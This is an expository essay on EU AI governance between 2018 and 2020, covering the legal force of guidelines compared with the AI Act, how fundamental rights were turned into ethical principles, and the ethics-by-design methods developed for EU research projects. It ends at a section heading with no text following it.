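# Ethics by design, necessity and proportionality in EU AI policy

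## The EU documents of 2018 to 2020 and their legal force

Between April 2018 and October 2020, the institutions of the European Union (EU) published a series of documents on how Europe should govern artificial intelligence (AI). They wrote mostly in terms of values, calling for AI to be "trustworthy" and "human-centric" and for developers to make it ethical by design. This means turning ethical principles into requirements that a system must meet from the first stage of development. The institutions also said that any use of AI that limits people's rights should be necessary, meaning that no less harmful measure would achieve the aim as well, and proportionate, meaning that the aim justifies the harm. The rules themselves should be proportionate in a different sense, meaning that EU legislation may not go beyond what its objective requires.

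None of the earlier AI documents were binding on companies, but some of their vocabulary became law in 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Readers today can easily miss this difference in legal force because the same phrases recur in all the documents and in the Act, and because outsiders can tell little from a title like "guidelines" or "resolution" about what happens to a company that ignores the text.

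### Who makes EU law

The European Commission is the EU's executive, the European Parliament is its directly elected assembly, and the Council of the European Union is made up of ministers from the national governments. According to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the usual route to a law begins with a proposal from the Commission. Parliament and the Council may each amend it, and it becomes law only if both agree on the same text. They have up to three readings to do so, but more than 85 per cent of laws pass at the first reading or at the very start of the second.

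The European Commission keeps some control over a proposal after submitting it. According to its *Law-making process*, the Council needs unanimity to overrule the Commission's objection to an amendment, and the Commission can withdraw the proposal if it thinks the amendments change it too much.

With a few exceptions, the European Parliament cannot propose laws itself. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the two treaties on which the EU is based, allows it to ask the Commission for a proposal. According to *Article 225* (2016) on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a majority of all Parliament's members, not just of those voting, must support the request. The Commission's only legal duty is to give Parliament its reasons if it makes no proposal. *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*, a European Parliament press release,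 describes the Commission as "not obliged to act".

On 20 October 2020, Parliament used this power to request a regulation on ethical principles for AI, and annexed a draft. Parliament's official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), gives the vote as 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions. The votes in favour were well above the 353 needed for a majority of the 705 members.

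Such requests have a poor record. *The European Parliament as legislator* (Ridley, 2021) cites a study of Parliament's specific legislative requests between January 2017 and May 2019. The Commission replied to 66 per cent, met its three-month deadline for 11 per cent, and carried out what it had promised for 56 per cent. These figures combine formal Article 225 requests with the far more common resolutions that have no treaty basis, so they do not show the success rate of Article 225 requests alone. However, Ridley reports no clear evidence that the Commission gives the formal requests more weight.

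In July 2019, as candidate for Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen presented a programme to the European Parliament in which she promised to answer Article 225 resolutions "with a legislative act", subject to proportionality, good law-making practice and subsidiarity (the principle that the EU acts only where member states could not do the job well enough themselves). Ridley tests this promise against Parliament's later request for a directive on the right to switch off from work outside working hours. The Commission replied on time, relied on an amendment about the role of employers and unions, and left the matter to them. A revised agreement between Parliament and the Commission keeps the old deadlines. Their presidents signed it on 28 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership* (2026). The text,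 annexed to the European Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026), requires the Commission to reply within three months, and then to make a proposal within a year, include one in the following year's work programme, or give detailed reasons for doing nothing.

A proposal on AI did follow in April 2021, six months after the resolution. The timing is weak evidence that the resolution produced it, because the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published eight months before the resolution, already outlined a regulatory framework.

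### What each document could oblige anyone to do

Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) lists the EU's five formal legal acts: regulations, directives, decisions, recommendations and opinions. A regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so it takes effect without national legislation. A directive sets a result and lets each member state choose how to achieve it. A decision binds those it names. Recommendations and opinions are not binding.

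Guidelines, communications and white papers are not among the instruments listed in the treaty. They belong with what Riesenhuber, in *Legal Instruments of the EU (Others)*, calls atypical instruments, which developed in practice alongside the listed ones. Riesenhuber adds that lawyers classify an act by its content, not its title. The AI guidelines are guidelines in content as well as in title.

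| Instrument | Example on AI | Whom it obliges |
|---|---|---|
| Expert guidelines | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, April 2019 | Nobody; a company may follow them by choice |
| Communication | COM(2019) 168, April 2019 | Nobody outside the Commission, whose policy it states |
| White paper | COM(2020) 65, February 2020 | Nobody; it puts options out for comment |
| Parliament resolution under Article 225 | Resolution of 20 October 2020 | The Commission, which must give reasons if it proposes nothing |
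| Regulation | AI Act, 2024 | Everyone to whom its provisions apply, in every member state |

This ranking is partly a judgement, because the guidelines, the communication and the white paper are all legally non-binding. The communication and the white paper rank higher here because they come from the Commission, which can propose legislation, and companies can get some idea from them of what laws may follow.

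The guidelines came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people whom the Commission appointed in June 2018 to advise it. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group's first draft drew more than 500 comments, and the final version of 8 April 2019 contained seven requirements for trustworthy AI and a checklist for putting them into practice. Organisations could try out the checklist and send in criticism until 1 December 2019, and more than 350 did, by the Commission's count. The guidelines were not legally binding. A company that failed every item on the checklist and carried on as before broke no rule by doing so, though it may well have been breaking other laws, such as those on data protection.

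The Commission welcomed the seven requirements in its communication COM(2019) 168. This gave them political backing but did not change any company's duties. The White Paper was a further step towards legislation, though it was not itself legislation. In it, the Commission called the guidelines "non-binding", argued that a clear regulatory framework should be added to them, and invited governments, companies and the public to comment on a set of policy options. The consultation was due to run until 19 May 2020.

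### The Charter and private developers

When EU institutions write about values in AI, they often cite the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which is hard law. It guarantees rights such as human dignity, privacy, the protection of personal data, non-discrimination and a fair trial, and it has had the same legal rank as the EU treaties since 1 December 2009. However, a developer whose product violates one of these rights has usually not broken the Charter.

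The reason is Article 51 of EUR-Lex's *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2016), which addresses the Charter to the EU's own institutions and bodies, and to member states "only when they are implementing Union law". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Field of application of the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2021) sets out the case law. The Charter binds EU institutions even when they act outside the EU's legal framework, as the Commission did when it helped to negotiate the rescue of Cyprus's banks in 2013. For member states, much depends on whether an EU rule already governs the situation. Sweden had to respect the Charter when it prosecuted Mr Åkerberg Fransson for tax fraud, because part of the case concerned value added tax, which EU law requires member states to collect. The Charter did not apply to a Spanish scheme for paying the wages of dismissed workers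 whose employers had gone insolvent. The EU had the power to legislate in that area, but the scheme served a different purpose from the EU's directive on insolvent employers.

If the EU passes a law on AI, the Charter binds national authorities when they apply that law, because they are implementing EU law. Legislation therefore widens the reach of fundamental rights as well as adding duties of its own. Guidelines cannot widen that reach, even if they cite the Charter.

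Article 51 does not mention private companies, but in November 2018 the Court of Justice held that the Charter can still bind them. Martina Broßonn's husband had died before taking all his paid leave, and she claimed payment for the rest from his former employer, a private businessman named Willmeroth. German law did not allow the claim. The Court ruled that the Charter's right to paid annual leave is mandatory and unconditional, so she could rely on it directly against a private employer. A German court would have to set aside any national rules it could not interpret consistently with that right. The Court had reasoned similarly about non-discrimination earlier that year in *Egenberger*, another German case.

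The opening is narrow, though. Lecture slides from the Institute for European Law describe the Charter as filling "a very specific gap" in such cases. A directive already contained the same right and was meant to govern relations between private parties, but a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private party, so the Charter was needed to impose them. A job applicant might invoke the Charter against a company whose hiring software discriminates, because EU directives already forbid discrimination in employment. The Charter has no article on human oversight of software or on keeping records of how a system reached its output, so a person harmed by the lack of either needs a statute to rely on.

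In 2020, AI developers already had to obey EU law on data protection, equal treatment, consumer rights and product safety. According to the European Commission, however, feedback on the expert group's checklist had shown that in many economic sectors existing legislation did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The choice between guidelines and a statute therefore mattered more for some of the guidelines' seven requirements than for others. The guidelines on privacy and discrimination overlapped with duties that courts and regulators could already enforce, whereas developers in many sectors had no specific legal duty to provide for human oversight.

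### Timeline

- 25 April 2018: the Commission publishes its AI strategy, COM(2018) 237.
- June 2018: the Commission sets up the High-Level Expert Group on AI.
- December 2018: the expert group publishes its draft guidelines, and the Commission presents a Coordinated Plan of some 70 joint actions with the member states.
- April 2019: the expert group presents the final guidelines on 8 April, and the Commission welcomes the seven requirements in COM(2019) 168.
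- June 2019: the expert group publishes its policy recommendations.
- July 2019: von der Leyen promises AI legislation within her first 100 days in office.
- 19 February 2020: the Commission publishes the White Paper, COM(2020) 65.
- 20 October 2020: Parliament adopts its resolution asking for a regulation on ethical principles for AI.
- April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 2024: Parliament and the Council adopt the AI Act.

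Von der Leyen took office on 1 December 2019, and the White Paper appeared on her 81st day. In the programme she had presented to the European Parliament, she wrote "I will put forward legislation". The first page of the White Paper recalled her announcement of "a coordinated European approach on the human and ethical implications of AI" but omitted the word "legislation". It would be unfair to make too much of this, since the White Paper later tied her programme to a regulatory framework, and 100 days is too short to draft and consult on a statute of this size properly. The proposal came more than sixteen months into her term, and the AI Act followed three years after that. Throughout those years, the EU had an official account of good AI that developers could consult, endorse or ignore.

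## Fundamental rights as law and as ethics in the 2019 guidelines

The expert group based its guidelines on fundamental rights. This was an odd foundation for a document with no legal force, because fundamental rights are law and courts enforce them. The group therefore treated each right as both legal and moral. A right belongs to "lawful AI" insofar as a court can enforce it, and to "ethical AI" insofar as every person has it by being human, whether or not a court would help them. The third component of trustworthy AI, "robust AI", concerns accidental harm caused by AI systems. The group stated that the guidelines refer to fundamental rights only in the moral sense. According to a disclaimer, nothing in the text amounts to legal advice, creates legal rights or imposes legal obligations towards third parties.

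The guidelines call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, but they give guidance only on the ethical and robust parts. The group took it for granted that companies must obey the law. It named some of the relevant laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the directives against discrimination, but did not explain what they require.

### Why the group separated law from ethics

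The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, still mixed the legal and ethical senses of fundamental rights. It put fundamental rights in a chapter whose title ended in "Ethical Purpose", and it gave trustworthy AI only two components. The first was technical robustness, and the second combined fundamental rights, applicable regulation and ethical principles.

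Many commenters on the draft objected to this. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) reports that they thought the mixture was at best confusing, and at worst suggested ethics washing, the use of ethical commitments to look responsible while avoiding or delaying binding rules. The group set up a small "legal task force" to review the text, which separated lawful AI from ethical AI, clarified the two senses of fundamental rights, and stressed that the guidelines did not replace present or future regulation. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so this is a sympathetic insider's account.

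Some commenters also objected that the guidelines were not legally binding. Smuha replies that this objection was misdirected, because the Commission had asked the expert group for non-binding guidelines and such groups cannot make binding rules. That is a fair defence of the group, but it does not answer the objection to the Commission's choice.

The group started from rights partly for practical reasons. Under its rules, it had to adopt documents by consensus if it could, and its members came from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations. They did not share an ethical theory, and Smuha notes that even the word "bias" means something different to a computer scientist and an ethicist. Human rights were common ground, and starting from them also improved the chances that countries outside Europe would accept the framework.

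The approach worked in that every member signed and nobody used the right to attach a dissenting opinion. But agreeing that people have rights did not settle what those rights imply for AI. According to a caveat on the first page, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in the document, and they argued about the risks of artificial general intelligence until the last hour of their last meeting.

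### The forerunners

At the expert group's first meeting, in June 2018, a representative of another advisory body presented a ready-made list. That body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, had based nine principles on the values in the EU treaties and the Charter. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) lists them:

- human dignity
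- autonomy
- responsibility
- justice, equity and solidarity
- democracy
- rule of law and accountability
- security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity
- data protection and privacy
- sustainability

The ethicists who wrote this list separated ethics from law much less sharply than the expert group later did. Under dignity, they called for "(legal) limits" on leading people to believe they are dealing with a human being when they are dealing with a machine. They treated access to courts, redress and a fair trial as part of an ethical principle. They also asked the Commission to investigate whether existing legal instruments were enough, and offered their principles as a first step towards global standards and legislation.

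The other main forerunner was AI4People, an initiative of the European think tank Atomium-EISMD. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six existing sets of principles, including the nine above and lists from a UK parliamentary committee and the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, researchers and civil society groups. Most of the 47 principles they counted fitted under the four long used in medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which covers both whether people can understand how a system works and who is answerable for it.

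The expert group, which included Floridi, kept four of these five principles and dropped beneficence. Smuha lists beneficence among the group's most controversial points and says that opinions on it often did not divide between industry, academia and civil society. Beneficence fits awkwardly with a foundation in rights. People have a right not to be discriminated against by a company's software, but it is harder to argue that they have a right to benefit from it. A footnote in the guidelines credits AI4People with only four principles, which makes the group's list look closer to its source than it was.

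### From rights to a checklist

The guidelines move from abstract to concrete in four stages. The group began with five families of rights it thought especially relevant to AI. They cover human dignity, individual freedom, equality (including non-discrimination and solidarity), democracy together with justice and the rule of law, and citizens' rights such as voting. From these it drew four principles, which it called ethical imperatives and linked to particular articles of the Charter.

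| Principle | Charter rights linked to it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for human autonomy | Dignity (Article 1) and liberty (Article 6) | People keep control of their own decisions, and systems do not deceive or manipulate them |
| Prevention of harm | Physical and mental integrity (Article 3) | Systems neither cause harm nor make it worse, with special care for vulnerable people |
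| Fairness | Non-discrimination and the articles that follow it (Article 21 onwards) | Benefits and costs fall justly, nobody suffers unfair bias, and people can contest decisions |
| Explicability | Effective remedy and fair trial (Article 47) | People can learn what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a result |

The expert group described its principles as linked to or associated with fundamental rights, which is a much weaker claim than deriving them from those rights. The European Group on Ethics started from the same treaties and Charter and arrived at nine principles, including privacy. The Charter protects privacy and personal data in two separate articles, but the expert group gave privacy no principle of its own and brought it back at the next stage as an aspect of preventing harm. It did make explicability a principle, although that has no obvious right behind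 it. The expert group justified it indirectly, on the grounds that people cannot properly contest a decision that nobody can explain to them.

The third stage turns the principles into seven requirements for AI systems:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
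3. Privacy and data governance: the data are of good quality, and only people with a legitimate reason can get at them.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI and what it can and cannot do.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, future generations and other living beings.
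7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The sixth requirement partly retains beneficence. The group also suggested methods for meeting the requirements, including building them into a system's design.

The last stage is an assessment list of questions that developers and users of AI are meant to ask themselves about each requirement. In July 2020, after a trial period, the group issued a revised version, which the European Commission describes as a self-assessment checklist.

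### One right at every level

Suppose a firm ranks job applicants with software that places women below men with similar qualifications. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, religion, disability and age. In practice, a rejected woman could sue the firm for compensation under the national laws that implement the EU's equality directives and bind private employers. If she established facts that suggested discrimination, the firm would have to prove that there had been none. The courts also have a settled test for criteria that look neutral but put women at a particular disadvantage. Such a criterion is unlawful unless the firm can show that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it.

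She would have difficulty finding out, because applicants rarely see how a firm ranked the others. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that a German company did not have to tell Galina Meister, a software developer it had twice turned down without an interview, whether it had hired someone else. A court could, however, take a refusal to disclose any information into account as a sign of discrimination. Discrimination law is strong once claimants have some evidence, but it gives them limited help in getting it.

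The guidelines turn "no discrimination" into a principle of "fairness", which covers more people. The directives on employment cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. If the software marked down applicants from poor districts, they might have no claim under these directives, though some national laws go further. The treatment could still be unfair under the guidelines, whose idea of fairness includes equal opportunity and the just distribution of benefits and costs. Fairness is also procedural, so applicants should be able to contest the ranking, and an identifiable person or body should be accountable for it.

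But nobody can sue over a breach of this principle, and its meaning is much less settled. The group acknowledged that fairness has many interpretations. In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, Su (2022) argues that human rights law can supply authoritative definitions of contested terms such as fairness and equality. The guidelines instead move from a legal term that courts have spent decades defining to an ethical one that each firm has to define for itself.

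Under the requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, the firm should look for discriminatory bias when it collects the data and remove it where possible, because past hiring decisions may contain prejudice that the software will learn. It should also set up oversight of the system's purpose and design, and recruit people from varied backgrounds to work on it. The advantage is that the firm acts before anyone loses a job, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. But the requirement turns a ban on discriminatory results into advice to try to avoid them. A court would not accept "where possible" as a defence from an employer who had directly discriminated against women. The group also wrote that the public should be able to request that firms uphold the requirements, which gives applicants a good deal less than a legal claim would.

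Finally, the firm reaches the assessment list, which includes the question "Did you test for specific populations or problematic use cases?" This is more practical than any article of the Charter, because an engineer can act on it the same afternoon, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the rankings. But a firm could truthfully answer yes even if it found that the software ranked women lower and used it anyway. Another question is whether the firm has an adequate working definition of fairness, which the firm chooses itself.

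The group did warn that trustworthy AI is not a matter of ticking boxes, and a firm that answered in this way would be abusing the list and creating a record of what it knew. If the rejected woman sued and obtained that record, it could be the evidence that Meister lacked. This is the only way the voluntary checklist might strengthen the enforceable right, but it also gives a cautious firm a reason not to run the test, since the list has no legal force and the results might be used against the firm in court.

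### When principles conflict

Some commenters on the draft asked what to do when two principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Its example was predictive policing, which may prevent harm by reducing crime but may do so through surveillance that restricts people's liberty and privacy. The group admitted that nobody could expect practitioners to find the right solution from the principles alone, and gave them a procedure instead.

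The people responsible for a system should identify the interests and values at stake, openly acknowledge any conflict between them, and evaluate each trade-off by the risk it poses to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. They should give reasons for their decision and document it. They remain accountable for it and should keep reviewing whether it is still appropriate. The assessment list includes questions about how the firm decides on trade-offs and whether it has documented the decision.

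The group excluded some rights from this kind of weighing. It wrote that certain "fundamental rights and correlated principles are absolute" and gave human dignity as its example. If no ethically acceptable trade-off can be found, the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". That wording leaves room to redesign the system, but it is still the strictest instruction in the guidelines. Smuha cites the instruction to show that the group did not regard every principle as negotiable. The final text contains no list of forbidden uses because the group removed the "red lines" of earlier drafts.

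It is hard to tell how many trade-offs the absolute rights rule out. The group described dignity as the common root of all fundamental rights. If every breach of a right offends against dignity, almost nothing is left to balance, and the procedure for trade-offs serves little purpose. If only grave breaches count, practitioners need to know which ones, and they cannot work that out from a single example. Courts also struggle with the idea of dignity, but they hear both sides and publish their reasons. Under the guidelines, the firm that wants to use the system also decides whether its use is acceptable, and no outsider has to approve or even see the decision.

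The recruiting firm could easily face such a conflict, between non-discrimination and privacy. To find out whether its software disadvantages ethnic minorities, it may need to know applicants' ethnic origin, which many of them would rather not reveal. The procedure would have the firm consider both interests and write down its reasoning. This is sensible but incomplete, because the GDPR already restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and permits it only under listed conditions. The firm therefore cannot decide the whole trade-off itself, and it needs a lawyer to tell it which parts the law has already settled.

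### Where the law is silent or late

The best argument for treating rights as ethics as well as law is that obeying the law is not enough. The group gave three reasons for this: laws do not always keep up with technology, they can be out of step with ethical norms, and they may be badly suited to some issues. Smuha describes ethics and law as "both necessary, and neither sufficient".

The guidelines cite *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018), which makes this idea more precise by distinguishing "hard" from "soft" ethics. People draw on hard ethics when they make new laws or challenge existing ones, as the opponents of apartheid did. Soft ethics concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with the law, without trying to change the law or get round it. Floridi compares regulation to the rules of a game, which define the legal moves but not the good ones.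 In an example from his later work, an employer who pays staff more than the law requires is practising soft ethics.

Floridi thinks soft ethics is appropriate only where regulation is already "on the good side of the moral vs. immoral divide". He considers it a mistake to rely on soft ethics in China, North Korea or Russia, where agents disregard human rights, or in the United States, where he thinks hard ethics is needed to change existing regulation. He thinks soft ethics belongs in the EU, because its law already protects people fairly well and organisations can build on that.

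For discrimination in recruitment, the EU of 2019 arguably met the condition. A firm that had complied with the equality directives could sensibly ask what more it owed to applicants from poor districts. But existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover human oversight, transparency and traceability, as the Commission acknowledged in the White Paper the following year, so companies in those sectors had no specific legal requirements on these subjects to go beyond. By Floridi's definitions, these subjects needed hard ethics, meaning an argument for new law, but the guidelines treated them in the same voluntary terms as everything else.

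The guidelines also differ from the theory in how they use human rights. Floridi draws the space of soft ethics as a trapezoid, with feasibility as its base, legal compliance and human rights as its sides, and an open top. Human rights are thus a boundary within which ethical choices are made. The expert group instead used rights as the source of the ethical content. This gives the content a respectable origin but makes it harder for readers to see where the boundary lies.

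Floridi later lost faith in companies' willingness to do more than they must. In *The End of an Era* (Floridi, 2021), he concludes that self-regulation in the digital industry did not work and that law should replace it, "the sooner, the better". He still sees a role for soft ethics where law is absent, ambiguous or already sound, and he credits the expert group with providing the ethical framework for the AI Act. So he changed his mind about what voluntary ethics can achieve on its own, but kept the distinction between hard and soft ethics.

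### When a right becomes a value

The main objection to the group's approach is that it makes a duty look optional. People weigh values against each other, but a legal prohibition often rules out an option regardless of what might be gained from it. For example, an employer is not allowed to reject women because it expects men to bring in more revenue, however carefully it documents the comparison. An employer that has learned to think of equality as one value among several may treat the question as a trade-off and believe that it is behaving responsibly.

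Outside the EU debate, the Argentine research centre CELE has made a similar point. Its *Beyond Ethics*, which summarises a submission to the United Nations on global AI governance, warns that treating AI "as a separate ethical issue" may be problematic for human rights. CELE does not single out the guidelines, which are less open to this criticism than most ethical codes because they repeatedly refer the reader back to fundamental rights.

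The group replies that compliance with the law comes first and that ethical reflection begins only afterwards. This is logically sound, but it guides a firm only if the firm knows where the law stops, which the guidelines do not explain. The fifth requirement, for example, is titled "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", although the law often demands non-discrimination and mostly does not demand the other two. Nor does the assessment list mark which questions a firm has a legal duty to take seriously. A large company with a legal department can work this out, but a small one might reasonably conclude that it has no legal duty to address any of them, because the checklist is voluntary.

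The legal task force therefore solved only part of the problem. It made the guidelines consistent, because the introduction makes clear that ethics does not replace law. But it did not apply the distinction between them to the requirements and questions, which are the parts practitioners use. Marking each question as "required by law", "required in some cases" or "recommended" would have changed the form only modestly, but it would have taken a lot of work, since the answer varies by sector and country. It would also have meant giving legal guidance, which the group had decided not to do.

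### Smuha's later defence of a human-rights basis

In a later paper, *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance*, Smuha argues that human rights can provide a moral compass for governing AI, and responds to the criticism that they are "too Western, too individualistic, too narrow in scope and too abstract". Judging by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), some of her answers are stronger than others.

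She answers the charge that rights are Western by arguing that countries from around the world signed up to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that frequent violations do not show that the rights lack justification. She also rejects the charge of individualism, because healthy, free and well-educated individuals benefit society as a whole and most rights already allow for the interests of others. Courts have long experience of balancing the two. Both answers are reasonable, although harms spread thinly across a whole society, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news, still fit poorly into a framework that requires someone to show that their own right was violated.

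Critics consider rights too narrow in scope because they bind states and not companies. Smuha points out that states increasingly step in to enforce rights between private parties. This is true, but they generally do so by passing or applying laws, so her answer works only where there is a law to apply. She regards abstraction as partly a strength, because a broadly worded right can cover a technology its drafters did not foresee. The drawback is that judges may interpret it differently from case to case. Over time, principles become rules, which are more predictable but cope less well with new situations.

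Most of the advantages Smuha claims for human rights come from their legal side. Courts monitor and enforce them, a large body of case law shows how to balance them, and institutions hear complaints. The guidelines set that legal side apart and worked with the moral side, which offers fewer advantages, namely wide agreement and a general sense of direction. Smuha accepts that rights provide direction but not the mechanisms of a governance system. She wants the debate to move from calls for a human-rights approach to concrete steps, including legal responsibilities for the people who design and develop AI systems.

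## Ethics by design: building principles into a system

Ethics by design is the proposal to treat ethical requirements like requirements for speed or reliability, starting early in a system's development. A firm can fill in a checklist like the one in the 2019 guidelines when its product is nearly finished, but by then some problems are expensive to fix. For example, if the software keeps no record of how it reaches its outputs, the firm may have to rebuild much of it before anyone can audit it.

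The approach assumes that design choices are not morally neutral. Brey and Dainow (2023), in *Ethics by design for artificial intelligence*, give the example of an app that collects and spreads its users' personal information without their consent, which violates their privacy almost regardless of how they use it. In their account, considering a value during design makes the finished system more likely to respect it but does not guarantee good results, since some uses will always defeat the designer's intentions.

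People often argue for acting early by citing a dilemma described by David Collingridge, which *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. People can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma only partly supports ethics by design, because designers who act early do so when they know least about what their system will do.

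### Related approaches

Privacy by design is older than ethics by design, which Brey and Dainow suggest may be a generalisation of it. The AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* lists the seven principles of privacy by design set out by Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy commissioner. They include privacy as the default setting, end-to-end security, and "full functionality", the idea that a system can protect privacy without working less well. Ethics by design covers several values rather than privacy alone, and these can conflict, as privacy and non-discrimination did for the recruiting firm that needed to know its applicants' ethnic origin.

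Article 25 of the GDPR, "data protection by design and by default", made part of this idea a legal duty. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must build in safeguards such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), both when it plans the processing and while it carries it out. In deciding which safeguards to use, it may take cost, risk and the state of technology into account. By default, it may process only the personal data that it needs for each purpose. The maximum fine for a breach is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2022 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million under Article 25, after outsiders had used Facebook's search and contact tools to harvest users' details.

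Article 25 is much narrower than ethics by design. It covers only personal data and does not bind a software company that sells a system but does not decide how to process people's data.

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed in the United States from the 1990s, is closer in ambition to Brey and Dainow's method. Designers work out whom a system affects, study what those people value, and examine how technical choices help or harm those values. The main difference is that value-sensitive design puts more weight on finding out values from the people affected, whereas Brey and Dainow start from a fixed list of six.

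Ethics by design is separate from ethical review, in which outsiders examine a project at one point in time. A research ethics committee usually reads the project plan before work begins, and an auditor may examine the system after it is finished. These reviewers may identify a problem without being able to fix it. Ethics by design continues throughout development and gives most of the responsibility to the developers, who can change the system but are also judging their own work.

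### From a property of systems to a property of regulation

In its Coordinated Plan of December 2018, the Commission said Europe could lead the world in promoting ethics-by-design principles and a human-centric approach. Two months later, Parliament adopted a resolution on industrial policy for AI, stating that it "believes that any AI model deployed should have ethics by design" (quoted in Brey and Dainow). Parliament thus treated ethics by design as a property that an AI model either has or lacks.

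In its guidelines of April 2019, the expert group listed "by design" approaches, including ethics by design, among the technical methods for achieving trustworthy AI. It cited privacy by design and security by design as examples already in wide use. Developers were to explicitly link the abstract principles a system should respect to the specific decisions they made in building it. Companies were to identify from the start which norms their system had to meet.

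Parliament's resolution of October 2020 applied the phrase to legislation. According to paragraph 3 of the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), people can trust AI only if there is an "ethics-by-default and ethics-by-design regulatory framework". Parliament's reason was the asymmetry between those who use AI and those subject to it. For example, a person whose benefits claim is under suspicion cannot inspect the software or choose a different supplier, so the protection has to be in place before they encounter the software.

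The phrase "ethics by design" is ambiguous when applied to a *framework*, but the most natural reading is that the law should require developers to build ethics into their systems. Paragraph 5 supports this, because Parliament expected the approach to lead to "AI systems which incorporate Union ethical principles by design" (and to give the EU a competitive advantage). But paragraph 3 also defines the result in legal terms. The framework was to ensure that any AI put into operation "fully respects and complies with" the EU treaties, the Charter and other EU law. On that definition, ethics by design mostly means designing systems to comply with the law. This would still have changed a good deal, since the Charter does not generally bind private developers.

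Parliament's use of the word "ensures" was also ambitious. Brey and Dainow, who devised the fullest version of the method, say that nobody can guarantee that a system will uphold a value once it is in use. Parliament may have meant only that unlawful systems should not reach the market, and inspectors are as responsible for that as designers are.

Paragraph 3 also says that the approach should be in line with the precautionary principle, which allows legislators to act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established how likely it is. The approach and the principle both favour acting early, but they deal with uncertainty differently. A legislator can respond to an unknown risk by postponing or restricting a use, while a designer can do little about a harm that nobody has yet imagined, beyond keeping good records and making the system easy to change or switch off.

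### Brey and Dainow's method

Between 2019 and 2021, two EU-funded research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, developed a full method. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design* describes the problem as a lack of ethical awareness and guidance among researchers working on AI in EU programmes. Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow wrote the final version and then adapted it for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027.

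The resulting guidance, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), sets out six principles: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. These closely follow the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines. The main omission is security, which Dainow and Brey think ordinary development already covers.

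Each principle leads to requirements, and each requirement leads to tasks. There are 63 tasks in six phases. Transparency, for example, requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. During high-level design, the developers check that nobody could mistake any part of the system for a human. They build a notice telling users what the system is, and before release they test whether users have understood it.

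| Phase | Tasks | What the developers need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 2 | Whether the purpose of the system is acceptable |
| Requirements | 5 | Whether the planned tools, staff and budget allow an ethical design |
| High-level design | 21 | Which features will make explanation, oversight and audit possible |
| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Whether the data are lawful, accurate and representative |
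| Detailed design and development | 21 | Whether the working system is fair, secure and traceable |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Whether the system meets its requirements and people understand it |

The phases do not have to run in this order, and a team that works in short cycles may repeat some of them many times. Brey and Dainow gave engineers tasks because they thought it unrealistic to expect philosophical deliberation from them. But they recommend that an ethicist assess each project at the start for problems the standard tasks would miss.

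The guidance has less authority than its place on the Commission's website suggests. Applicants for funding do not have to follow it, and the disclaimer on its second page says that it "does not constitute official EU guidance", although Brey and Dainow call it the EU's "official guideline document". The published version still contains what look like two reviewers' comments in the middle of the section on privacy.

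Funded projects do have other obligations. *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for EU grant applicants, requires all AI systems in their projects to be ethical and to comply with the values in the Charter. In slides on Horizon Europe's ethics rules, Karatzas (2022) notes that the programme has added AI to the ethics issues applicants must consider, and that they must exercise due diligence about the trustworthiness of any AI they use or develop. Ethics by design is one way to show that they have done so.

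### A tool that ranks benefit claims

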